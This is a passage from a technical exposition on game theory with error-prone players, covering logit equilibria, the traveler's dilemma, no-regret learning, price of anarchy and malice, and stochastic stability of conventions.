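| 80 cents | 120 | close to 80 in the last four rounds |
| 50 cents | somewhat above 120 | approached 80 |
| 20 or 25 cents | mostly between 100 and 150 | mostly between 100 and 150 |
| 5 or 10 cents | 180 | rose slightly |

The Nash prediction is 80 in every row. An airline that relied on it could set a penalty of five cents and expect the lowest possible claims, but it would pay out more than twice what it expected.

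Holt shows how the errors build on each other in a simplified version with claims in steps of ten cents, a penalty of 10 and a precision of 0.1 (payoffs are in cents). If a player is certain that the other will claim 80, any higher claim costs her only 10. The logit rule then has her claim 80 just 18 percent of the time, and her average claim is 133. Against someone who behaves like that, claiming 80 earns 88 cents on average and claiming 180 earns 124. A player who expects such errors therefore raises her own claim, and the average rises to 166. After two more rounds of this reasoning it settles at 178, about the level in the experiment. (The ten-cent steps help a little, because undercutting a matching claim by one step then only breaks even.)

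With a penalty of 50, the player claims 80 about 93 percent of the time in the first calculation, and higher claims remain unattractive. The average claim settles at about 87. Holt reports that it converges to 80, but it cannot reach 80 exactly because every claim still has some chance of being made.

The earlier formula for strict equilibria, g/(g + M), explains why the two cases differ so much. It guarantees that 80 stays a best response if the other player errs less than 7 percent of the time when the penalty is 10, and less than 19 percent when it is 50. The higher penalty also makes errors less frequent. Capra and her co-authors estimated a precision of about 0.12 from their data, close to the value in Holt's example.

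Players can lose money by sticking to the equilibrium. In a classroom game with a penalty of 10, one team's opponents claimed 195, 117, 117 and 100 in the first four rounds. Claiming 80 each time would have earned the team 360 cents, and claiming 200 each time would have earned it 489. Holt also mentions a Nobel laureate in economics who played an online version against the recorded claims of law students, which averaged around 180. He kept his claims near 130 and earned about 25 percent less than the student who had faced the same opponents.

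Errors can also make group size matter when the equilibria do not depend on it. In an experiment by Van Huyck and colleagues, each player chose an effort level from 1 to 7 and earned 60 plus 20 times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 times her own. Everyone choosing 7 is a strict equilibrium whatever the group size, and the best one for every player. If players choose between two adjacent levels, the higher one earns more only if the chance that all the others choose it exceeds one half. With one partner, this requires an error rate below 50 percent, but with 14 others the rate must be below about 4.8 percent. Fixed pairs in the experiment usually reached 7, while in every group of 14 to 16 people the lowest effort fell to 1.

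### When everyone errs slightly

A designer can also ask which choice rules she can implement if all players follow the logit rule. Tumennasan (2011), in *To Err is Human*, answers this for players who almost never make mistakes. His solution concept, the limiting logit equilibrium, is a limit of logit equilibria as the precision grows without bound.

Every strict Nash equilibrium is a limiting logit equilibrium. When the other players' behaviour is close to a strict equilibrium, each player's equilibrium action remains her only best response, so at high precision she plays it almost all the time. Logit responses to any behaviour in a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium therefore stay in that neighbourhood, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it contains a logit equilibrium. The neighbourhood can be made smaller as precision rises, so these logit equilibria converge to the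 strict equilibrium.

Equilibria that are not strict can fail, even if they are trembling-hand perfect. In the earlier example, a guest nearly always uses the front entrance and a guard chooses which of two side doors to watch. Suppose the guest gets 1 from the front, 0.5 from the west door and 0 from the east door. The guest's mistakes then favour the west door, and a guard who responded to the slightest difference would always watch it. Under the logit rule with β = 10, however, the guest uses the west door by mistake only 0.7 percent of the time, so the guard gains little by watching it and does so only 51.7 percent of the time. At β = 20 the figure is 50.02 percent. The guard becomes more sensitive to payoffs as β grows, but the guest's mistakes become exponentially rarer, so the guard's choice approaches an even split between the two doors.

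Tumennasan proves more generally that an equilibrium without randomisation is never a limiting logit equilibrium if exactly one player has more than one best response to it. The same is true if some player has another action that does at least as well whatever the others do, because under the logit rule she would choose that other action at least as often. This second condition rules out the equilibrium in which both partners vote no.

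He then looks for mechanisms that deliver every desired outcome through a strict equilibrium. Strictness depends only on how players rank the outcomes, so the designer does not need to know how strongly they prefer one to another. Tumennasan gives another reason for using strict equilibria, a three-player example in which halving one player's payoffs is supposed to stop a non-strict equilibrium from being a limiting logit equilibrium. Each player chooses A or B, and everyone gets a positive payoff unless two or more choose B. He assumes that the two players with equal payoffs err equally often, and the example fails without that assumption. With payoffs of 1, 0.5 and 1 and β = 1,000, there is a logit equilibrium in which the three players choose B with probabilities of about 0.00002, 0.45 and 1.08 percent. All three probabilities go to zero as β grows, so everyone choosing A is still a limiting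 logit equilibrium.

This kind of implementation requires the choice rule to satisfy two conditions. The first is quasimonotonicity: if the rule selects an outcome a in one state of the world but not in another, some player must have an alternative that is strictly worse than a in the first state and at least as good as a in the second. Otherwise, every deviation that hurts a player in the first state would also hurt that player in the second, and the strict equilibrium that produces a would persist in the second state, where the rule doesn't select a. Maskin's monotonicity, the k = 0 case of Eliaz's condition, instead allows indifference in the first state and requires a strict preference for the alternative in the second. It is therefore equivalent to quasimonotonicity if no player is ever indifferent.

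Under the second condition, "no worst alternative", the rule never selects any player's worst outcome. No strict equilibrium can produce such an outcome, because the player who ranks it worst could not lose by deviating. With at least three players, the two conditions are also sufficient if each player has an outcome, such as a heavy fine, that she likes least in every state.

The proof uses a mechanism in which each player names an outcome, names the state twice and adds a 0 or a 1. If everyone names the same permitted outcome, gives the same state both times and adds a 0, the group gets that outcome. A lone dissenter normally gets her worst outcome. But if she names the others' state first and a different state second, she can choose an outcome that would hurt her if the others were right but not if they were wrong.

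When a player names two different states, the final digit never affects the outcome, so she has two equivalent messages and is equally likely to send either. No such message can therefore be part of an equilibrium without randomisation. If everyone agrees on a false state that leads to a wrong outcome, quasimonotonicity ensures that some player can make a challenge that leaves her no worse off. Either she gains by making it, or at least one player randomises among equally good messages. In both cases, the lie is not a limiting logit equilibrium. Unlike Eliaz's general mechanism, this one needs no contest over the highest number, but it relies on ignoring equilibria in which players randomise.

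Tumennasan assumes that everyone errs slightly, while Eliaz assumes that a few players may make any mistake, so different rules can be implemented under each assumption. Eliaz has to exclude a homeowner's right to decide whether to sell, but this rule satisfies quasimonotonicity because her own ranking changes whenever the right decision does. The designer can implement it for players who rarely err by adding a fine for each person as a worse alternative. But any single slip from the truthful equilibrium then leads to an outcome the erring player likes less, often her fine. If seven players each err 1 percent of the time, this happens in about 7 percent of cases. Eliaz's mechanisms still produce the right outcome after such slips.

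A designer also can't learn from the theory how precise the players must be. With four outcomes and two states, Tumennasan's mechanism gives each player 32 possible messages. If each of the 31 wrong messages lowers her payoff by 1, then at a precision of β = 5 she errs 17 percent of the time even when nobody else does, compared with 0.7 percent if she had only one wrong message. At β = 10, she errs 0.14 percent of the time with 31 wrong messages. Tumennasan points out that no mechanism works at every precision, because players with a precision near zero choose almost at random.

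### Whether the theory can fail a test

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove that quantal response equilibrium can fit any pattern of behaviour in any finite game if economists can choose the error distribution freely, as long as every action has positive probability. This remains true if the errors must average zero and be independent across actions, or if they must have the same distribution for every action. Requiring both independence and identical distributions does rule out some behaviour.

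*Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) gives a simple example in which a player usually chooses the worse of two actions, even though her errors in valuing them average zero. The actions are worth 1 and 2. She values the better one correctly, but her error for the worse one is +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1. She therefore values the worse action at 3, and chooses it, 90 percent of the time.

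One reply is to restrict how players respond to payoffs, whatever the source of the errors. In a regular quantal response equilibrium, every action has positive probability, and choice probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs. If an action's expected payoff rises while the others stay fixed, the player chooses it more often. She also chooses better actions more often than worse ones, which rules out the example above.

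These conditions can be demanding. Consider this game, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 9, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Down | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In the Nash equilibrium, the row player chooses Up half the time and the column player chooses Left one time in six. In a regular equilibrium, the probability of Up must be at least one half, and that of Left must be between one sixth and one half. These bounds allow a sixth of all possible pairs of probabilities. The logit rule with β = 1 gives about 76 percent for Up and 26 percent for Left.

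The Nash probability of Up depends only on the column player's payoffs, so it does not change if the 9 falls to 1. But in every regular equilibrium, the row player chooses Up less often after the change. Goeree and his co-authors report laboratory data consistent with this prediction. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* narrows the predictions further by adding symmetry conditions across players and actions.

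In their 2018 primer, Goeree and colleagues call the criticism irrelevant in practice, since applied work nearly always assumes independent and identically distributed errors. That assumption answers the charge that the theory can fit anything, but this does not show that it is right, because a player may find some actions harder to evaluate than others. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3, and she judges the last two almost perfectly, but her error in judging the first has a variance of 10. She then chooses the worst action about 26 percent of the time and the middle one almost never, which violates regularity even though the errors are not contrived.

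Haile and colleagues say that their theorem does not refute the theory, and they recommend testing it across several games with the same error distribution. Such tests have had mixed results. Capra and her co-authors used a single distribution to account for the effect of the penalty in the traveler's dilemma. A later study of auctions rejected a fixed distribution, and Camerer, Ho and Chong found that a fixed distribution did poorly across games. The best-fitting distribution also changes as players gain experience.

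Under the logit rule, multiplying all payoffs by ten has the same effect as multiplying the precision by ten, so choices should become much less noisy. Goeree and colleagues cite an experiment by Laury and Holt in which raising payoffs from several dollars to several hundred did not reduce the variation in choices. A designer should therefore be cautious about estimating β in a trial with small payoffs and using it to predict behaviour when payoffs are much larger.

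### When the logit equilibrium is unique

Even a known precision β does not give a clear prediction if the game has several logit equilibria. Suppose many people choose between two messaging apps, and each person loses an amount equal to the share of people on the other app. If an extra share s moves to the first app, its payoff advantage rises by 2s. Under the logit rule, a small change d in the payoff difference changes the probability of a choice by at most βd/4. The shift therefore raises the probability of choosing the first app by at most βs/2, which is less than s when β is below 2.

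Below that threshold, an even split is the only equilibrium. At β = 3 there are also two equilibria in which about 93 percent of people use the same app, one for each app. The theory alone does not determine which equilibrium will prevail.

Wang (2026), in *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points*, extends this calculation to any number of actions, provided that payoffs are linear in the shares of people choosing each action. Wang proves that if the precision multiplied by the strength of the interaction is below 2, the logit equilibrium is unique and repeated logit responses converge to it from any starting point. The strength is the largest factor by which a shift in the shares can change relative payoffs, and it equals 1 for the two apps. At a product of 1.5, each repetition cuts the distance to the equilibrium by at least a quarter. Standard arguments had guaranteed uniqueness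 only for a product below 1, which requires people to choose more randomly.

The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. The equilibrium can also be unique at any precision if players have little information. *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion* (Osawa, 2026) studies players who observe the actions of k randomly chosen others, treat this sample as the whole population and then apply the logit rule. If k = 1, the equilibrium is unique in every game of this kind.

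Suppose two people now each get a payoff of 2 if both use the better app, 1 if both use the worse one, and 0 if they use different apps. With full information, everyone using the worse app is a strict equilibrium, so it remains a limiting logit equilibrium. If each person instead looks at one other user and β = 2, she picks the better app 98 percent of the time after seeing someone use it and 12 percent of the time after seeing someone use the worse one. The shares then stay constant only when about 87 percent of people use the better app.

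With two observations, seeing the better app once is enough to make it the best response. If 10 percent of people use it, 19 percent of samples include at least one user, so its share grows. Osawa proves that the equilibrium is again unique for every level of noise and approaches everyone using the better app as the noise vanishes. Sampling errors therefore remove an equilibrium that the logit rule alone would keep.

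## Guarantees based on regret instead of equilibrium

To predict where play settles, a designer needs to know how players err and often in what order they move. She needs to know neither if she assumes only that, over many rounds, each player does nearly as well as they would have by playing their best single action every time. A player can meet this standard without knowing the game or finding an equilibrium, whatever mistakes the others make. In many games, this assumption is also enough to limit the group's total loss.

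### How a no-regret rule protects its user

Let a_t be a player's action in round t, o_t what the others did and u her payoff. Her regret over T rounds is

max over a of Σ u(a, o_t) − Σ u(a_t, o_t).

A no-regret rule chooses actions so that expected regret per round goes to zero as the number of rounds T grows, whatever the other players do. One such rule, multiplicative weights, applies the logit rule to past payoffs. The player picks each action with probability proportional to exp(η × the total payoff that action would have earned so far), where η is the learning rate. She has to randomise because an opponent who could predict her actions could make each one a bad choice.

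The proof is short. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and there are m actions. Add up the weights exp(η × total) of all the actions. The logarithm of this sum starts at ln m, and by a standard inequality it rises in each round by at most η times the player's expected payoff plus η²/8. After T rounds, the sum is at least the weight of the best action. Therefore

η × (best action's total) ≤ ln m + η × (her expected total) + η²T/8.

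Her expected regret is thus at most ln m/η + ηT/8. The best choice of η reduces this bound to √(T ln m/2). With two actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 59, or 0.006 per round.

The proof assumes nothing about the other players, who may make mistakes, conspire or try to hurt the player. Blum and Mansour, in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, describe several rules with guarantees of this kind against any opponent. If the player herself fails to carry out the rule's choice with probability p, her expected regret rises by at most p per round.

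In Maskin's energy game, a no-regret rule lets Alice earn nearly as much as she would by always playing the better of her two actions, even if she doesn't know how often Bob errs. But the guarantee covers only Alice's payoff. If Bob errs often enough to make Bottom better for her, she learns to play Bottom, and the authority doesn't get the oil it wanted.

### Coarse correlated equilibrium

Players who all follow no-regret rules may never settle on a Nash equilibrium, but the long-run frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of actions under which no player could gain on average by committing in advance to one fixed action. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies this condition, but so do many distributions in which the players' actions are correlated.

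*Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) gives an example that can be restated in terms of traffic. Four drivers choose among six parallel roads, numbered 0 to 5, and each road takes as many minutes as it has drivers. Every day a coin toss determines whether all four use the even or the odd roads. They then split up at random among those three roads, with two drivers on one road and one on each of the others.

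The average trip takes 1.5 minutes. A driver who always took road 0 would have it to herself on half the days and share it with one other driver, on average, on the rest. Her trips would also average 1.5 minutes, so nobody has any regret. Yet each driver could always finish in 1 minute by taking the road numbered one higher than the one she was assigned (or road 0 instead of road 5), since nobody else uses it that day. A correlated equilibrium is stricter and rules out such gains, because it requires that players have no reason to deviate even after learning their assigned actions.

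### The price of anarchy and smoothness

The price of anarchy is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. Suppose three drivers each choose between two routes, and each road again takes as many minutes as it has drivers:

| Driver | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1, B1 | A2, B2, B3 |
| 2 | A2, B2 | A3, B1, B3 |
| 3 | A3, B3 | A1, B1, B2 |

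If everyone takes the short route, each trip takes 2 minutes, for a total of 6. If everyone takes the long route, each trip takes 5 minutes, for a total of 15. If one driver then switches to the short route, she shares one road with one other driver and the other road with two, so her trip still takes 5 minutes. Everyone taking the long route is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and the price of anarchy is at least 15/6, or 2.5.

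This is a congestion game, in which players choose sets of resources and the cost of each resource depends on how many players use it. Costs are affine if a resource with x users costs each of them ax + b, where a and b are nonnegative. The price of anarchy in affine congestion games is at most 2.5, and Roughgarden shows that the standard proof of this bound applies to much more than equilibria.

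Let C_i be player i's cost and C the total. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every two outcomes s and s*,

Σ C_i(s*_i, s_−i) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s).

On the left, each player in turn switches alone to her action in s* while the others stay at s, and the sum adds up the switchers' costs. Now let s be an equilibrium and s* the cheapest outcome. No player gains by switching, so

C(s) = Σ C_i(s) ≤ Σ C_i(s*_i, s_−i) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s).

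If μ is below 1, rearranging gives C(s) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) × C(s*).

In the traffic example, suppose z drivers use a road in s and y drivers use it in s*. If one of those y drivers switched alone to her route in s*, she would find at most z + 1 drivers on the road, including herself. The delays of all y drivers on that road, each counted this way, therefore add up to at most y(z + 1). Since y and z are whole numbers, this is at most (5/3)y² + (1/3)z², where y² and z² are the total delays on the road in s* and s. Summing this inequality over all roads gives λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, and hence a bound of 2.5. The same values work for all affine costs.

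The derivation uses the equilibrium assumption only once, to show that each player's cost is no higher than that of a fixed action. The same is true on average for a player with no regret. The bound therefore also holds for coarse correlated equilibria and for the average cost of no-regret play, even if play never settles. If player i has an average regret of r_i per round, the bound rises by Σ r_i/(1 − μ). Three drivers with a regret of 0.1 minutes each would average at most 15.45 minutes in total instead of 15. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) likewise states that the loss grows in proportion to the players' error for approximate coarse correlated equilibria.

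Some bounds on the price of anarchy do not hold for no-regret play. *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy* (Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2008) studies players who spread jobs over n identical machines. If the designer's only goal is to minimize the load on the busiest machine, that load in the worst Nash equilibrium is of order log n/log log n times the optimum. Under no-regret play it can be of order √n times the optimum, because players can have low average delays even when some machine is overloaded in every round.

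### Players who are slightly worse than best responders

Suppose that each player's cost is at most 1 + e times what any fixed alternative would have cost her. For example, a driver who takes the quickest route nine times in ten and a route twice as slow the rest of the time has e = 0.1. The derivation now gives

C(s) ≤ (1 + e)(λC(s*) + μC(s)),

and therefore

C(s) ≤ (1 + e)λ/(1 − μ(1 + e)) × C(s*),

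as long as μ(1 + e) is below 1. For affine congestion games, the factor is 5(1 + e)/(2 − e):

| e | Limit on total cost, relative to the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 |
| 0.01 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 2.89 |
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 |

At e = 2 this limit becomes infinite, but Roughgarden notes that other values of λ and μ still give finite bounds there.

In the chain game, even very rare mistakes could keep play away from the equilibrium if the order of moves was unfavourable. By contrast, the bound here barely changes when e is one percent, whatever the number of players or the order of their moves. In exchange for this stability, the designer accepts a weaker goal, since even players who make no mistakes may take two and a half times as long as necessary.

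### Erratic and malicious players

Blum and colleagues also consider Byzantine players, who may do anything. In one of their games, souvenir sellers choose where to put their stands each day, and each tourist buys from the first stand on his route. With 600 tourists and four sellers, a seller who minimises regret averages at least about 100 sales a day in the long run, whatever the other three do. If she stayed away, the other three would average 200 sales each, so she could expect at least 100 by putting her stand in the same place as a randomly chosen rival's. Blum and colleagues extend this argument to rivals who move every day.

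They also study valid games, which include Singh and Brown's surveillance drones. In these games, each player earns at least what she adds to a shared total, contributions have diminishing returns, and the players' combined earnings never exceed the total. Suppose two drones that minimise regret could together cover areas worth 1, and any number of broken drones join them. If covering more never reduces the total, all the drones together still cover areas worth at least ½ on average in the long run.

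To see why, suppose the average were below ½. If both working drones added their parts of the best plan to the existing coverage, the total would reach at least 1, a gain of more than ½. Because returns diminish, the payoffs the two drones would get by switching separately add up to at least as much as that gain. But their current payoffs add up to less than ½, so at least one drone would get a higher payoff by sticking to its part of the plan, which means it has regret. The guarantee does not include half of what the broken drones could have contributed if they worked. Blum and colleagues add that in some other games, Byzantine players can do unlimited harm.

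If costs are affine, the smoothness argument still bounds the other drivers' total cost when some drivers are hostile. Let E be the total delay that the hostile drivers would add if everyone else followed the best plan. The bound then rises from 2.5C(s*) to 2.5C(s*) + 1.5E. In the three-driver game, a hostile driver on A1 and B1 would add 2 minutes of delay to the best plan, so the bound rises from 15 to 18. *The Price of Malice in Linear Congestion Games* (Roth, 2008) examines this class of games.

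The price of malice has more than one definition. *Congestion Games with Malicious Players* (Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou, 2008) defines it as the rate at which the average delay rises, relative to its original level, as a small share of the traffic becomes malicious. Suppose traffic can use any of ten identical roads, and connections with no delay let a driver go through several in turn. Each road's delay equals its share of the total traffic. Ordinary drivers use one road each and have a delay of 0.1. If 1 percent of the traffic becomes malicious and goes through all ten roads, the delay on each road becomes 0.099 + 0.01 = 0.109. This is a 9 percent increase, so the price of malice is 9. With a hundred roads, it would be 99.

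A malicious player can also make the others better off. Babaioff and colleagues describe a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which players can also inspect. Everyone starts with 10. A defector gains 1 and reduces each other player's payoff by 3. An inspector loses 20 and reduces each cooperator's payoff by 4 and each defector's by 8. Three self-interested players all defect and end with 5 each. If one of them instead wants to hurt the others as much as possible, she inspects, and the other two cooperate to avoid the larger loss and end with 6 each. Babaioff and colleagues call such an improvement a windfall of malice and show that it can also occur in road networks.

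*When Selfish Meets Evil* (Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, 2006) introduced the price of malice with a game about computer viruses. Each player owns one computer on a grid and can install protection at a cost of 1. A virus then starts at a random computer and spreads through neighbouring unprotected ones, and each infection costs the owner L. With 10,000 computers and L = 100, a player in an unprotected cluster of 100 has a 1 percent chance of infection, so her expected loss is 1 and she is indifferent about protection. A malicious player who only pretends to have protection can connect two such clusters into one of 201 computers, which raises the expected loss of each of the other 200 owners to 2.01.

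If the selfish players don't know about the b malicious ones, the price of malice grows in proportion to 1 + b²/L + b³/(sL), where s is the number of selfish players and b is less than about L/2. *A Review of The Price of Malice and the Price of Anarchy* (Dabrowski, 2006) restates this bound and the corresponding one for players who know b and prepare for the worst. More of these cautious players install protection, which can make the group better off than it would be with no malicious players. Schmid (2007) calls this improvement the fear factor in *On the Impact of Malicious Players in Distributed Systems*. The bound in Dabrowski's review implies that the fear factor is at most about 27.

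The size of this effect is hard to interpret. Moscibroda and colleagues divide the worst cost ratio with malicious players by the worst ratio without them, but Babaioff and colleagues object that the two ratios may come from different problem instances. The benefit also depends on extremely cautious players who fear the worst possible arrangement of attackers.

### Small errors about costs

Even without a hostile player, small changes in costs can push best-response play from a good state to a bad one. Maria-Florina Balcan, Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour call the resulting loss the price of uncertainty. They found that tiny fluctuations in costs can be very harmful in some potential games, while other potential games can withstand large fluctuations.

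Suppose 20 firms share a data line that costs 99 a month and split the bill equally. Firm k could instead buy its own line for 100/k, except that firm 1 would pay 98. Firm 20 pays 4.95 for its share and would pay 5 for its own line, so it stays, as do all the others. If the price of the shared line temporarily rises 2 percent, firm 20's share rises to 5.05 and it leaves. The remaining 19 firms now pay 5.31 each, and firm 19 can get its own line for 5.26, so it leaves too. The other firms leave one by one for the same reason, ending with firm 1.

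When the price returns to 99, no firm wants to go back alone, because it would have to pay the whole bill. The firms now spend about 358 a month in total instead of 99. The new state is a strict Nash equilibrium, so the firms have zero regret, and measuring regret does not reveal the problem. A smoothness bound for this game would have to cover this state too, so it can remain valid even when a small disturbance more than triples the actual cost.

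### The 2026 criticism

In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) argue that we can learn too little about how players behave from regret and the price of anarchy. Some of their objections concern the worst cases behind the bounds. In the three-driver game, suppose each driver means to take the long route but errs with probability p. The long route then takes 5 + p minutes on average and the short one 5 − 3p, so any chance of error makes the short route better. Piliouras and colleagues prove that the standard worst-case equilibria for affine congestion games are unstable under a broad class of learning dynamics.

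A defender of the 2.5 bound can answer that it is still a valid upper limit, even if play rarely comes close to it. Making the short route slightly slower would also turn the bad equilibrium into a strict one, which survives if mistakes are rare enough. Piliouras and colleagues reply that even then, only a negligible share of starting points would lead to that equilibrium.

They also object that the price of anarchy depends on how the analyst counts costs. If every driver in the example has a ten-minute walk to her car, the totals become 45 and 36 minutes, and the ratio falls from 2.5 to 1.25 even though the walk doesn't affect anyone's incentives. Conversely, the ratio has no upper limit if b may be negative, as for a machine that takes 1 second for one job and 2 more seconds for each further job. A designer can avoid part of this problem by stating the loss as a difference in minutes, which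 is 9 with or without the walk.

Low regret also allows some bad play. Piliouras and colleagues prove that in some smooth games, players can have vanishing regret while all playing strictly dominated actions in every round. Suppose two friends each earn 1 when they are in the same café, and either can walk there or pay 0.1 for a taxi. They alternate between two cafés together and always take taxis, so each earns 0.9 a round. Neither has any regret, because a friend who always walked to one of the cafés would have earned only 0.5 a round on average. Yet walking to a café always earns 0.1 more than taking a taxi there.

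They chose the learning rules in their proof to produce this result. With multiplicative weights, the friends would not keep taking taxis. Taking a taxi earns a friend 0.1 less per round than walking to the same café, so after t rounds she takes it exp(−0.1ηt) times as often as she walks there. With η = 0.03, she takes it 5 percent as often after 1,000 rounds and about 0.01 percent as often after 3,000. A designer can also require low swap regret, which compares a player's results with what she would have earned by replacing one action with another every time she used it. This requirement excludes dominated actions in the long run.

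Vanishing regret does not make play predictable. Piliouras and colleagues construct games with six players and two actions each in which swap regret vanishes at the fastest possible rate while play remains chaotic. The chaos requires exactly symmetric starting points, which have probability zero if the start is random. In their simulations, slightly asymmetric starts led to different cycles instead of an equilibrium. Any smoothness bound on average cost still holds in such cases, but a designer cannot use it to predict what will happen on a particular day.

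In their most striking result, a large population chooses between two identical roads, where the delay on each is the p-th power of its traffic. If drivers use multiplicative weights with too high a learning rate, they overreact to yesterday's traffic and nearly all of them swing back and forth between the roads. As the learning rate grows, the total delay approaches 2^p times the optimum, or 16 times for p = 4.

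This does not contradict the regret-based bound, because these drivers have high regret. A driver who always took the same road would find it almost empty every other day, cutting her average delay by about half. Blum, Even-Dar and Ligett (2010) show that traffic does approach equilibrium when drivers have low regret, at a rate that depends on their regret bounds and on how steeply delays can rise. This can take very long if delays rise steeply. Piliouras and colleagues estimate that drivers on m roads need on the order of m^(2p) rounds to achieve low regret relative to the equilibrium delay. For ten roads, this is about 100 rounds if delays are linear (p = 1) and 100 million if p = 4.

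## Does the pattern of mistakes decide the long-run outcome?

A regret bound limits how much a group can lose, but it doesn't predict where play will settle. Two papers from 1993 showed that in many games with several strict equilibria, rare mistakes that never stop will keep players at one particular equilibrium almost all the time. Vanishing trembles alone can't single out an equilibrium in these games, because strict equilibria pass every standard refinement test. But the 1993 prediction depends on how error rates vary between situations, how many players move at once and how long play lasts.

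### Counting errors

The two papers are *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, by Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and Peyton Young's *The Evolution of Conventions*. Suppose 100 people play this game with one another in every period:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| B | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |

Each person plays a best response to the previous period's shares of A and B, but with probability p does the opposite by mistake. If a share x of the population plays A, then A earns 4x on average and B earns 2x + 3(1 − x), or 3 − x. A is therefore the best response when more than 60 percent play A. (At exactly 60 percent the two actions tie, which can change the counts below by one.)

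Without mistakes, a population in which everyone plays A (all-A) or everyone plays B (all-B) would stay that way forever. With mistakes, it leaves all-A when at least 41 people err in the same period, and leaves all-B when at least 61 do. At an error rate of 1 percent, the probabilities of this happening in a given period are about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵⁴ for all-A and 6 × 10⁻⁹⁵ for all-B. The population therefore spends about 5 × 10⁻⁴¹ of its time around all-A in the long run, and this share approaches zero as the error rate does.

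A state is stochastically stable if it keeps a positive long-run probability as the error rate goes to zero. All-B is the only such state here, although everyone would earn more at all-A. B is also the risk-dominant action, the best response to someone equally likely to play A or B (B earns 2.5 on average, and A earns 2). In symmetric two-action games of this kind, the number of errors needed favours the risk-dominant action, because fewer than half the players need to err to establish it.

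In Young's model, players respond to a random sample of past play instead of the whole population's latest actions. His method also covers games with more than two conventions. For each convention, the theorist finds the set of moves between conventions that leads to it from all the others with the fewest errors in total. The convention with the smallest total number of errors is stochastically stable.

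### How long the change takes

At a 1 percent error rate, a population that starts at all-A takes about 10⁵⁴ periods on average to leave that state. Even at a billion periods a second, that is more than 10²⁷ times the age of the universe. With 1,000 players, the average rises to about 10⁵¹⁴ periods. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, concludes that history largely determines play in large populations where anyone may meet anyone. A designer who finds such a population at all-A can therefore treat that state as permanent, even though it is not stochastically stable.

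Change can be far quicker if people interact only with their neighbours. Suppose the 100 players stand in a circle and each plays only with the two players next to her. B is then a best response as soon as one neighbour plays it. If two adjacent players slip to B in the same period, both stay there and the players on either side of them switch too. The block grows by two players per period and covers the circle after 49 more periods. At p = 0.01, some adjacent pair slips together about once every 100 periods. A block of A players in an all-B circle shrinks from both ends, so all-B is hard to leave.

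Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, notes that the speed of this process does not depend on population size, because a small cluster can start it anywhere. *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion* makes the same point about new technologies, which can become established in small, close-knit groups before they spread, and reports that network experiments support this.

Ellison's *Basins of Attraction* (2000) shows that populations also change conventions faster when they can do so in a series of small steps. If a population can rest after 20 errors and finish the change with 21 more, it does not need 41 errors at once. The wait then grows roughly like 1/p²¹ instead of 1/p⁴¹, as long as falling back is no easier than going on.

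### Reversing the prediction

Comparing 41 mistakes with 61 determines the outcome only because the error rate is the same at both conventions. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, show what happens when the rates differ, using the same game with all payoffs doubled. Suppose players err with probability p² when A is the best response and p when B is. Leaving all-A then has probability of order p⁸², while leaving all-B still has probability of order p⁶¹, so the population spends nearly all its time at all-A as p goes to zero.

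Any exponent above 61/41, or about 1.49, produces this reversal. At exactly 61/41, multiplying one of the error rates by a suitable constant can produce any split of time between the two conventions. Bergin and Lipman prove more generally that any long-run pattern that is possible without mistakes is the limit for some choice of vanishing error rates. Their theorem requires that mistakes make every state reachable, that the process changes continuously with the error rates, and that the chance of leaving a state depends only on the error rate in that state.

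They give reasons why mistake rates might vary, but do not argue that the rates in their example are the right ones. If mistakes are really experiments, people at all-A have little reason to experiment, because everyone already earns the highest payoff in the game. People at all-B might experiment in the hope of reaching all-A. If mistakes are errors of calculation, they should be more common in complicated situations.

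Error rates can also depend on experience. Bergin and Lipman cite a model by Lawrence Blume in which the error rate in a state falls quickly with the number of visits, and again many long-run outcomes are possible. Even a very slow decline can have this effect. If the error rate in period t is proportional to t^(−c), the chance of 41 simultaneous errors falls like t^(−41c). The sum of these chances over all periods is infinite only if c is at most 1/41. If c is larger, the population eventually stays with whichever convention it has reached. At c = 1/41, the error rate takes 10⁴¹ periods to fall to a tenth of its initial value.

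The prediction is also sensitive to actions that nobody should ever choose, an objection that Weidenholzer attributes to Kim and Wong. Suppose players can also choose C, which is strictly dominated by A and pays −1 against A or B and 0 against C. Against a C player, A earns 400 and B earns 0. If everyone is playing B and one person plays C by mistake, A earns 4 on average and B earns 2.97, so everybody switches to A. One error is now enough to leave all-B, while leaving all-A still takes 41.

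Local interaction weakens both objections. On the circle, a single slip to C converts only the two neighbours, and everyone is back at B within three periods. If errors have probability p² where A is the best response, two adjacent slips from all-A have probability p⁴, so at p = 0.01 some adjacent pair slips together about once in a million periods. Leaving all-A is therefore slow, but leaving all-B is still much harder. Weidenholzer reports an argument by Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi that the error model stops affecting the long-run outcome on such networks once the population is large enough. For a circle of fixed size, Bergin and Lipman's theorem still applies.

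### Error rates based on losses

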